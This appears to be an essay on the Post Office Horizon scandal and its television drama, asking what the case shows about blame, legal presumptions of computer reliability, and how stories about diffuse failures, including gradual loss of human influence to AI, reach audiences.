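People who think stories need someone to blame can point to Vennells. The drama uses her real name, and audiences plainly wanted somebody to be angry with. But replacing her would not have prevented most of the convictions, because the Post Office prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2014, about one a week, and she became chief executive only in 2012. A different chief executive might well have reopened the old cases after the accountants' report and saved the victims years of waiting.

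The drama also held people responsible instead of blaming a system. The inquiry found that some employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Hughes could show ordinary staff repeating that fiction and executives defending it, and still make it fairly clear who was more to blame.

Millions of people watched a story about faulty accounts that had no killer machine and nobody who had set out to jail the innocent, which should encourage critics of villain stories. But the case weakens their explanation of why people overlook such failures. People ignored the sub-postmasters because the story was complicated, reached them in pieces, and seemed to be about a few dishonest shopkeepers. Hardly anyone ignored them because of worries about a fictional AI like Skynet.

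The response also addressed only part of the problem. Under a rule from around the time Horizon arrived, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence about Horizon. A petition about one executive's honour got over a million signatures, while the government did not ask for views on changing the rule until January 2025. The 2024 law also left out people convicted over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that was also faulty.

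Hughes also had court rulings to draw on. By the time she wrote the series, a judge had ruled that the software was unreliable and the Court of Appeal had cleared Hamilton, so viewers knew whom to believe. Someone writing about a gradual loss of human influence to AI may have no such ruling, and would first have to find someone like Jo Hamilton, whose loss viewers could see on screen.
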